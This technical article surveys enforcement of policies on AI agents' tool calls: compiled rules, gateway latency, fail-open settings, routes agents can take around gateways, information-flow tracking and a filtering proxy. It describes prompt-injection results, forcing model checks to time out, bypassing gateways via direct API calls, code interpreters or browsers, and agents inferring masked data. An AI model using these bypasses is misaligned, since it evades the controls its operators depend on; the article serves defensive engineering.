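The policies also blocked reading. Judging from the paper's figures, 94 of the 216 ordinary runs without a write were blocked with typed tools, although the paper says such runs cannot be blocked. The study set out to measure coverage, and it does not report how many of the translated rules were wrong or how many tasks an agent could complete under them. The researchers warn that developers tend to switch off policies that are too strict.

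### How NOMOS compiles a policy document

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports the fullest measurements. Its compiler, which doesn't use Cedar, turns a policy document into rules for a gate in front of an agent's tools. Each rule contains a condition, the tools it applies to and the policy sentence it came from.

A person writes the possible conditions in advance, such as `cabin_is_basic_economy`, so a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, only has to match each sentence of the written requirements with a condition and some tools. The model does this five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the runs. At run time, the gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't create an approval by claiming to have one.

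Many of the model's draft rules could not have worked. In the airline policy from a public benchmark, 29 of 79 drafts had a structural defect:

| Defect | Airline drafts |
|---|---|
| Applied to every tool without a usable limit | 11 |
| Tested an argument that the tool doesn't take | 8 |
| Required something that no tool could provide | 5 |
| Demanded confirmation for harmless lookups | 5 |

In the retail policy, 7 of 53 drafts were defective. Four of them turned "authenticate the user" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could have got past the first step. A schema check wouldn't catch this error, because all the tools exist.

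The compiler finds these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and two small tables, without a mathematical solver. It repairs or rejects faulty rules and merges duplicates, which left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate run with all the checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A frontier model made some of the same mistakes, so the checks are still needed with a better model.

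A compiled rule can be well formed but reverse the written requirement. A telecom policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler produced a rule that blocked these requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules on recorded runs in which the agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Using only successful runs gives better evidence that the blocked calls were legitimate, and the medical-records study lacked this evidence.

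### Violations and completed tasks

Yu and colleagues then ran agents with and without the compiled rules. A separate, hand-written checker counted violations among the calls that changed data:

| | Violations without rules | Violations with rules | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 39.2% | 47.6% |
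| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant. But the airline agent became more consistent, with significant gains in the share of tasks it completed two, three or four times in a row. It also made far fewer changes, because the gate blocked 226 attempts. Many of those changes would have made the task fail anyway, since an improper cancellation leaves the booking in the wrong state.

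The violation rates depend on how one reads the confirmation requirement. The airline's policy requires the customer to confirm before the agent changes a booking, and the checker required a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the rate without rules falls from 66.3% to 36.8% for the airline and from 30.8% to 13.6% for retail. The compiled rules still reduce violations under that reading, to 2.6% and 5.3% respectively.

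Two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations. One of these clauses concerned where refunds may go. A missing rule produces no error message, so a company needs to go through its written requirements and mark which clauses have a policy.

A rule can also forbid more than the written policy does. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocked changes to both the flights and the cabin, although the policy allows cabin upgrades. The researchers' hand-written version had the same fault, and they found it only when they examined individual refusals.

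### When the rules block legitimate work

The cost to legitimate work was much higher in some of the prompt injection tests. The benchmark for these, AgentDojo, has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page for each of four settings and compiled it:

| Setting | Successful attacks, without and with rules | Harmless tasks completed, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
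| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

The losses in banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance, but the others are not. The rules mostly let an agent act only on people, accounts and links that the user has named. Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay, or have paid them before. But Slack users ask for things like a summary of the article a colleague posted, and the agent has to find the link itself. The gate can't distinguish that link from one an attacker planted.

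An earlier version of the Slack rules was less strict because one rule tested a field that most of the guarded tools don't have. Under that version, agents completed 57.1% of the harmless tasks, but 14.3% of the attacks succeeded. Repairing the rule stopped the attacks, but it also prevented agents from completing most of the harmless tasks they had still been able to complete.

No attacks succeeded in banking, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent sent an unrequested payment to someone in the account's history, which the policy allows. The compiler and gate are proprietary, so outsiders can inspect the published rules but can't reproduce the compilation.

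A company that wants an agent to work in Slack would need a different requirement, perhaps one that also allows links to approved sites. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether such an exception would let the attacks succeed again.

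## How long a check takes

A check on a tool call can include up to four steps: evaluating the rule, sending the request over a network to the gateway, fetching facts about the caller or earlier calls, and asking a model for a judgment. Published figures often cover only rule evaluation, which is the fastest. Microsoft gives rough times for all four:

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Evaluating the rule | Under 0.1 ms |
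| Network round trip | 1–10 ms |
| Verifying a signature | 1–3 ms |
| Looking up an agent's trust score | Under 1 ms |
| Calling a language model | 200–2,000 ms |

The time for a model call comes from Microsoft's benchmark page, and the other times come from Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*. The network, signature and lookup times describe messages between agents that use Microsoft's toolkit, so they are only a rough guide to a gateway from AWS or Google. But in these figures, a network trip takes at least ten times as long as evaluating the rule, and a model call takes at least 20 times as long as the network trip.

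### What the published figures measure

When Amazon announced AgentCore Policy in December 2025, it claimed that the service checks agents' actions "in milliseconds". It didn't say how it measured this, whether the figure was an average, or whether it included the time to reach the gateway. Amazon made the claim before policies could use Bedrock Guardrails. Those checks are probably slower because they need the extra service call that Jinno describes.

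AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* puts the typical time for Cedar alone at less than 1 ms, even with hundreds of policies, based on reports from application developers.

Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, ran a controlled test on an AWS server, with permission rules modelled on Google Drive and GitHub. They timed 100,000 random requests for each size of data set. The median time was 4 to 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for the Drive rules and about 11 for the GitHub rules. At least 99% of requests took less than 10 microseconds with the Drive rules and less than 20 with the GitHub rules. These timings cover only rule evaluation, since all the policies and data were already in memory and the test excluded parsing the policies and handling web requests.

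Cedar's median check was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego's, the other main language for Microsoft's Agent Control Specification. But the test rules depend on groups inside other groups, which Cedar follows automatically and a Rego policy has to search for. The refund rule has none, so the gap would probably be smaller there. Even on the largest Drive data set, Rego's median was only 0.68 ms.

*Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party overview of Microsoft's toolkit, gives a median of 0.012 ms for a single rule. Microsoft's benchmark page of 4 April 2026 lists 0.0054 ms for one rule and 0.0119 ms for 50. The overview may have given the 50-rule figure for one rule by mistake, or its figure may come from another test run. Adding trust checks and a tamper-evident audit log raises the median to 0.069 ms, about two-thirds of which is spent writing the log. The tests ran inside one program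 on a Windows computer, with no network.

No one seems to have published independent end-to-end timings of AgentCore Policy, and the same may be true of Google's Agent Gateway. Google's sample configurations set a one-second timeout, which limits how long the gateway waits but doesn't show how long a check usually takes.

### Why Cedar's evaluation time is bounded

Because Cedar has no loops, evaluation time usually grows in proportion to the size of the input. In the worst case it grows with the square of that size, which AWS attributes to certain set operations. For example, a simple program that tests whether every item in one list appears in another may compare every item in the first with every item in the second, so doubling the length of both lists would quadruple the number of comparisons.

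Because policies can't change any data, the engine can also evaluate several at once. An application can save more time by giving the engine only the policies whose scope could match the request. AWS calls this policy slicing. When Cutler and colleagues rewrote their rules as many small policies, each for one user and one resource, Cedar ran much more slowly until they turned slicing on.

Slicing by resource would do little to shorten checks for a single busy AgentCore gateway, because the gateway is the resource in every request. However, AgentCore limits the policies for one resource to 200 KB, which also limits the work a check can involve.

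### Reading the session's history

To check a temporal policy, such as a cap on total transfers, the engine must also read the session's log. AgentCore evaluates temporal conditions on every request. AWS gives no figures for how much longer a check takes as the log grows.

The simplest way to calculate a 24-hour total would be to read every event in that window. On the thousandth transfer of the day, the engine would read about 1,000 events, and by then it would have read about 500,000 over the day. A better method would keep a running total and subtract each transfer as it leaves the window. It isn't clear which method AgentCore uses.

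AWS's quotas cap a check at 75 temporal operators (25 policies with three each). Windows are limited to 24 hours, so the engine can ignore events older than that. But the quotas for temporal policies don't limit the number of events within a window, so checks in a busy session could still get slower as events accumulate.

Each session handles only one authorization request at a time, which can add a further wait. If an agent sends ten calls at once and each check takes 5 ms, the last call waits 45 ms before its check begins. Giving each user a permanent session ID would lengthen both the log and the queue.

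### A model as the checker

Yu and colleagues compared their NOMOS gate, which enforces rules compiled from a written policy, with a model that judges each change to the data. They built this verifier themselves, in the style of a system called PolicyGuard, and ran both on 250 simulated airline conversations:

| | No enforcement | NOMOS gate | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per conversation | 20.1 s | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |
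| Model calls for checking | 0 | 0 | 347 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |

The mean time was 74% longer with the verifier than with the gate. The verifier made about 1.4 judgments per conversation, so if those judgments account for the whole difference, each took roughly 11 seconds, much longer than Microsoft's estimate for a model call. The verifier reads the entire conversation for each judgment, and some of the extra time may come from agents retrying after a refusal.

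The gate took an average of 3 microseconds per decision over 1,801 recorded calls. That is too short to explain why conversations took 1.2 seconds longer with the gate than without enforcement. The difference more likely comes from chance and the extra steps an agent takes after the gate refuses a call. Reducing unnecessary refusals would therefore speed up agents more than a faster policy engine would.

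The verifier took extra time without significantly increasing the number of completed tasks. When Yu and colleagues used a local model as the verifier, it completed 16% of tasks on all five attempts, compared with 32% for the gate. A better-tuned verifier might be faster or more accurate. These tasks also mostly test rules that fixed conditions can express, so the results don't show that a model is a poor judge of whether an email reveals financial results.

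### A task with 40 tool calls

The effect on a user depends on how many checks a task needs. Suppose an agent prepares a customer report, with these assumptions:

- It makes 40 tool calls, one after another.
- Each step takes two seconds without a check, 1.5 for the agent's model and 0.5 for the tool.
- A rule check takes 5 ms, including a short network trip.
- A model check takes 800 ms.
- No check refuses a call.

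| Checks | Time added | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 80 s |
| Rules on all 40 calls | 0.2 s | 80.2 s |
| Model on all 40 calls | 32 s | 112 s |
| Rules on all 40, model on five outside emails | 4.2 s | 84.2 s |

Users wouldn't notice an extra 0.2 seconds, most of which is network time. At the 11 microseconds per decision that Cutler and colleagues measured for the GitHub rules, Cedar would spend less than half a millisecond on all 40 decisions. The 32-second delay would be noticeable, but limiting the model to outside emails avoids most of it.

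Averages can hide occasional slow checks. If one check in a hundred is slow, and slow checks occur independently, about a third of tasks with 40 tool calls will include at least one. The 99th percentile is therefore more useful than the median for judging what users will experience during a long task.

### Measuring a live gateway

A company can measure the steps separately. For rules that use history, AWS publishes a metric called `TemporalLatency`, the time in milliseconds that the engine spends on temporal policies. Each evaluation adds one sample, so the number of samples equals the number of evaluations. If the company turns on tracing, the record of each request includes the same time, whether temporal evaluation ran, and the timestamp used to order the event. The company can plot this time against session length to see whether checks slow down as sessions get longer. AWS's *Amazon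 Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* notes that these records need a one-time setup.

The gateway's own `Latency` metric covers more. AWS defines it as the time from receiving a request to starting the response, and reports the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles. This presumably includes the tool's running time. To isolate the policy check, a team could call a tool that returns immediately on a test gateway, first without a policy engine and then with one. The difference in latency would include fetching facts and any guardrail check, but not travel time from the agent to the gateway, which the team has to measure at the agent.

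### Request quotas

As of September 2026, AWS allows 200 tool calls and tool listings per second by default. This limit applies both to each gateway and to the whole account in a Region, so splitting traffic between two gateways doesn't help unless AWS raises the account's quota. The agent in the example makes about one call every two seconds, so the quota would support about 400 such agents working at once.

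There is also a default limit of 5,000 simultaneous connections, which a company making 200 calls per second would reach if its tools took an average of 25 seconds to respond. Temporal policies also depend on signed tokens from AgentCore Identity, which has a default quota of 200 requests per second for each method of obtaining a token. If the gateway needs a new token for every call, raising only the gateway's quota won't let it handle more calls.

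AWS can raise all of these quotas on request except the limit of five new policies per second. At that rate, rebuilding a full engine of 1,000 policies would take at least 200 seconds.

### When the AWS engine fails

AWS doesn't appear to state outright whether AgentCore allows or refuses calls when the policy engine is unreachable. The known failures, such as a missing IAM permission or a failed guardrail check, suggest that it refuses them. Jinno's *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* describes a case from the preview period in which policy evaluation failed while a client was requesting the list of tools, and the client received an internal server error. AgentCore's rate limits, by contrast, fail open by default.

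AWS's *Errors* lists HTTP status 403 for a denial by the policy engine and 500 for an internal fault. An agent shouldn't repeat a denied call unchanged, but it could reasonably retry after a fault. Before retrying a payment, it should check whether the money has moved, because the tool may have run despite the error. The gateway counts 5xx errors under `SystemErrors` and requests over quota under `Throttles`, so an administrator can set separate alarms for outages and heavy traffic.

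An error in a single policy can be more dangerous than an outage. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error during evaluation and decides using the others. The engine may then refuse a call that the ignored policy would have permitted, or allow one that it would have forbidden. For example, if one policy permits refunds and another forbids those above $500, an error in the second would remove the limit.

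Checking policies against the schema prevents type errors if requests also match the schema. But a whole-number amount still caused an evaluation error in chaosreload's test, so a team that writes its refund limit as a forbid should test it with both 900 and 900.00.

### When the Google engine fails

Google leaves the choice to the customer, through the `failOpen` setting on each authorization extension, including the link to Identity-Aware Proxy (IAP).

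In April 2026, Google Cloud's sample for that link set `failOpen` to `false`, which blocks calls during an outage. The sample had changed to `true` in July and was back to `false` by September. A company that copied the July version may still have a gateway that stops enforcing access rules whenever IAP is down. In June, the Chinese edition of Google Cloud's guide, *使用 Service Extensions 委派授權*, also had `true` for Model Armor, the content filter.

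The timeout matters as much as `failOpen`. Google's samples allow one second, while a sample from Pulumi, which makes software for configuring cloud services, allows 100 ms and blocks on failure. The shorter limit leaves plenty of time to evaluate a rule, but if the extension also had to look up an approval in a database that took 150 ms to answer, the gateway would refuse every share sale, including the approved ones.

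A model check that usually takes 800 ms has only 200 ms to spare under a one-second limit. With `failOpen: true`, any call whose check times out goes through unchecked. An attacker might cause a timeout by adding enough text to an email to slow the model down. An extension that relies on a model should therefore block the call when the check fails, and its timeout should be well above the slowest times seen in testing.

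## Actions the gateway does not see

A check's speed and whether it fails safely matter only for actions that reach it. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, J. P. Anderson described a reference monitor, a program that checks every access to protected data and that nobody can bypass. Security engineers call checking every access "complete mediation".

An agent can act by routes that don't pass through the gateway, so checking every tool call at the gateway doesn't cover everything the agent does. When a call does reach the gateway, the policy engine may still be unable to determine what the call will do, or what the tool will do after it starts.

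### Routes around the gateway

Suppose Dana's agent has a refund tool behind AgentCore's gateway, and its own program includes a Python function that sends web requests. The gateway refuses a $900 refund through the tool. If the agent has the payment company's key, it can use the Python function to request the same refund directly, and no policy applies.

The gateway cannot check calls to local tools, because those calls never leave the agent's machine. Such tools are common. Strands Agents, for example, offers tools for running shell commands and editing files, which work inside a container if the developer sets one up and otherwise on the host computer.

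AgentCore also has a built-in browser and a code interpreter, which runs scripts that the agent writes. AWS gives the interpreter three network modes:

| Mode | What a script can reach |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Limited AWS services, including S3 file storage |
| Public | The internet |
| VPC | The customer's private network |

In public mode, a script can contact any website. Policy evaluates calls to a gateway's tools, so it presumably never checks the script's own requests and could at most check the call that started the script. Similarly, an agent that clicks a refund button in the browser moves money without calling `process_refund`.

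Google's gateway covers more, because an agent's ordinary web requests go through it as well as its tool calls. But this applies only to agents that the customer has connected to a gateway. Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway* lists several exceptions and conditions:

- Customers can't connect agents created before 29 April 2026.
- On the incoming side, the gateway covers only two ways of querying an agent, `query` and `streamQuery`. A request through `asyncQuery` gets no content scan there.
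- If the customer supplies the agent's container, it needs the gateway's certificate, because the gateway decrypts outgoing traffic to inspect it.
- Google's separate threat detection service for hosted agents doesn't work on connected agents.

An agent that isn't connected to a gateway works normally and gets no refusals, so people may not notice the mistake. Google Cloud has a command that shows an agent's gateway and returns `null` if there is none.

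Microsoft's toolkit runs inside the agent's program, so it can check local functions that no gateway receives. However, once it allows a shell command, its hooks don't cover the programs that the command starts. An agent on another cloud uses a company's gateway only if the agent's developer routes calls through it. Agent framework flaws that became known in August 2026 made tools reachable without a model turn, so model-level safeguards never ran.

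### Network limits, credentials and sandboxes

The most direct remedy is a network that lets the agent contact only the gateway and its language model. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* explains how to connect agents, the code interpreter and the browser to a company's private network. The remedy also requires firewall rules. AWS presents the connection as a way to reach private databases and internal services, so without those rules it may give a script direct access to the records the gateway is meant to protect.

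AWS's automated check *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* reports any custom code interpreter in public or sandbox mode. It tests only the mode, so an interpreter on a private network with an open route to the internet would pass.

On Google's platform, an administrator can block the creation or updating of any agent that doesn't name an approved gateway. The rule takes up to 15 minutes to take effect. An agent already running without a gateway can presumably keep running without one until somebody tries to update it.

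A company can also keep credentials away from the agent. If only the gateway has the payment company's key, Dana's agent can still send a direct refund request, but the payment company will reject it. This works even if the firewall lets the request through. It doesn't help with the fourth test rule, because posting unreleased results on a public website may not require a credential.

A sandbox can combine both controls. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes AWS's version, which was a developer preview for Apple-silicon Macs in October 2026. The operating system confines the agent, which can reach outside the sandbox only through a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker for MCP servers or a network gateway. Each of these requests a decision from a local Dogwood engine. The agent has placeholders instead of its configured keys, and the network gateway substitutes the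 real keys as a request leaves.

All four checkpoints write to one event history, so a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent reads a customer file, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. But a developer can also use a settings file to give the agent direct access to files, and the engine then has no record of those reads. If the developer grants access to the customer folder this way, the rule will never apply.

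Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that Strands Box has more code to trust than simpler sandboxes, including complex interpreters, and that a bug in that code could let an action bypass policy.

### When the call is one long string

An ordinary web gateway that can't parse MCP has trouble telling one tool from another, because calls to the same server go to the same address. The July 2026 version of the MCP specification puts the tool's name in a request header, so such a gateway can block `delete_database` or count calls to `process_refund` without reading the body. It can't enforce a $500 limit on refunds from the name alone. Something must also check that the header matches the body, or a caller could name a harmless tool in the header and call a dangerous one in the body.

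For a general-purpose tool, even the name and arguments may reveal little. These two calls have the same effect:

```
copy_file    {"source": "data/servers.csv",
              "destination": "scratch/report.txt"}

run_command  {"command": "cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt"}
```

A policy can compare the source in a `copy_file` call with a list of confidential files, but for `run_command` it can only search the command's text. A rule against any command that contains `servers.csv` would block a harmless count of the file's lines. It would also miss a script that opens the file if the command itself doesn't include the file's name.

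Cloudflare's *Sandbox* shows a real tool of this kind, which takes a Bash command as its only argument. Cloudflare runs the commands in a separate virtual machine that can't read the agent's stored data, and the example turns internet access off, so the exact command matters much less. This works well for building and testing code, but an agent that has to upload something needs more selective control of internet access.

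### Tether's running example

Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and two universities built a system that judges a command by what it does when it runs. Their paper, *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent that may read a confidential inventory, `data/servers.csv`, and may upload harmless reports to `api.github.com`. The agent uploads a report, overwrites the report file with the inventory, and uploads that file again. The two upload commands are identical, so a stateless rule can't allow the first and refuse the second.

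Tether handles each command in four steps:

1. It runs the command in a temporary layer on top of the file system, so the real files don't change. A local proxy holds any outgoing web request.
2. It records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, read it or connect to a server.
3. It translates these into a few general actions, such as `copy` and `uploadNet`.
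4. It checks the actions against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether saves the changes and releases the web request. Otherwise it discards both.

To connect one command with the next, Tether keeps a label for every file. Let σ(f) be the label of file f, T the label of everything the agent itself has read, and ⊔ the stricter of two labels. Slightly simplified, the main rules are:

- **Copying** f to g sets σ(g) to σ(f).
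- **Reading** f changes T to T ⊔ σ(f).
- **Writing** to g changes σ(g) to σ(g) ⊔ T.
- **Uploading** f is allowed only if T ⊔ σ(f) is Public.

In the example, the inventory starts as Sensitive and everything else as Public:

| Command | Report's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny |

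If the agent first copies the inventory through several temporary files, each copy keeps the label and Tether still blocks the upload. The contents never reach the agent's model, so copying doesn't change T, and the agent can still upload an unrelated public file.

Dogwood records events but doesn't label files. Sistla and colleagues argue that its policies can therefore trace data only through a fixed number of copies. The Strands Box rule that blocks all web requests after a confidential read doesn't depend on the number of copies, but it would also block the unrelated public file.

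Tether has to infer how a program used the data it read. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data from the first file as having passed to the second, even if none did. This prevents missed leaks but causes some false alarms.

The policy language is built in Lean 4, a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs about them. The researchers proved seven properties of their test policy, including that Secret data never reaches an outside host. These proofs cover action sequences of any length, which Cedar's analysis can't do. But they are about the general actions in step 3, so they hold for a real computer only if Tether translates the system calls correctly. An AI agent told to break the system exposed several faults in the translation. As the researchers fixed these faults over three versions, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0%.

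### What Tether blocked

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two public benchmarks. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command. One version of Auto Mode used its default rules, and another also received Tether's policy:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
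| Auto Mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because the command that starts a script doesn't show what the script will do. With Tether's policy, though, Auto Mode blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether did.

Tether got its perfect score on a test that included only runs in which it could trace and interpret every action. This left out runs with background processes or database queries. Tether can refuse such actions, but many legitimate tasks need them. The researchers also refined the policy on runs from the benchmark until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, so both error rates are probably lower than a company would see with a new policy on new tasks.

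Some attacks can get past any system of this kind. An agent with permission to edit a program may insert a malicious line, which looks like any other edit at the level of files and network requests. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other need a check on what the content means.

Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved changes to protected files that weren't part of the task, which a company might well want to stop. Another 17 were blocked because of commands such as a text search of the whole disk, which opens secret files along with everything else. The prototype slows commands down noticeably and decrypts web traffic only for simulated sites, so it is not ready to use with an agent doing real work.

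### What the tool does after the check

Tether works on a computer that the company controls, but many tools run on somebody else's server, where the company can't trace anything. For example, the gateway can approve a call to save a note, and the server may then publish the note on a shared page.

AgentCore's schema doesn't reveal when a tool behaves differently from its description, because AWS generates the schema from the descriptions that the tools supply. Suppose a refund tool's description gives the amount in dollars, but a server update makes the tool pay in euros. A call for 500 still satisfies the policy, and the customer receives more than $500. A company can reduce this risk by reviewing server updates and comparing actual refunds with the approved calls.

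A tool can also return data that the agent should not see. To introduce TOLAP, its software for controlling access to individual objects, AWS gives the example of an agent that queries a clinical database. The agent has permission to use the tool, its token is valid and the gateway logs the call, but none of this determines which patients' records the agent should receive.

### A boundary that checks both directions

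Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) at the data company Redpanda tested a stricter design in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. Their proxy sits between the agent and its tools and can alter both requests and responses. It can narrow a database query, remove records or fields from the result and mask passwords in the remaining text. In AgentCore, a company would have to write an interceptor to do this.

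Their guarantees depend on several conditions:

- Every relevant call and every complete response passes through the proxy.
- The platform supplies the agent's identity, and the agent can't change it through a tool's arguments.
- A connector translates each call and response into actions, records and fields without leaving out anything that a policy needs.
- The credentials for the underlying system stay behind the proxy.
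- If the proxy can't identify the agent, load the policy or evaluate it, it blocks the call.

The condition on the connector is hard to meet with existing tools. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, in which only 234 declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone has to write and maintain that description, or the proxy can't identify which field contains the email address.

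The test used simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work requests. It had 71 tasks and 3,621 trials in all. The main comparison, across four models, gave every agent the same six data-handling rules in its prompt and added the proxy for half of the trials:

| Outcome | Prompt rules only | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
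| Exact protected value in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Request fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Request fulfilled safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules mostly changed what the agents wrote. Without them, exact protected values appeared in 27.5% of answers, but protected data reached the model only slightly more often (55.1%) than it did with them. A second model's review of the answers also came too late, because by then the data had reached the agent and any forbidden change had been made.

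The overall failure rates exaggerate the benefit somewhat, because some scenarios had more variants than others. When each scenario counts equally, the proxy reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9. Fulfilled requests fell partly because twelve tasks asked for something that the proxy was supposed to refuse or hold, and these counted as unfulfilled. Only five tasks were supposed to pass unchanged, so the test can't show how often the proxy would disrupt ordinary work.

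Another part of the test, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, is especially relevant to gateways that can only allow or deny a call. The researchers started with controls that could refuse calls, narrow queries and drop whole records, and then added finer ones:

| Controls | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| Calls, queries and records | 46.7% |
| Plus removing fields | 69.4% |
| Plus masking fields and limiting writes | 88.6% |
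| Plus masking patterns in text | 100.0% |

Allowed records often contained a field that the agent shouldn't have received, and the first set of controls couldn't remove it. The 100% figure applies to the passwords and similar values in this test. Pattern masking isn't guaranteed to find every secret in free text.

The proxy also didn't stop agents from inferring hidden data. In four trials with the full set of controls, an agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another trial, the agent couldn't read the email field but could still filter by it. It asked how many records had an address containing a particular name, and a count of one confirmed a match. The researchers suggest rounding the counts, refusing to report very small groups or limiting repeated queries, but they didn't test any of these.
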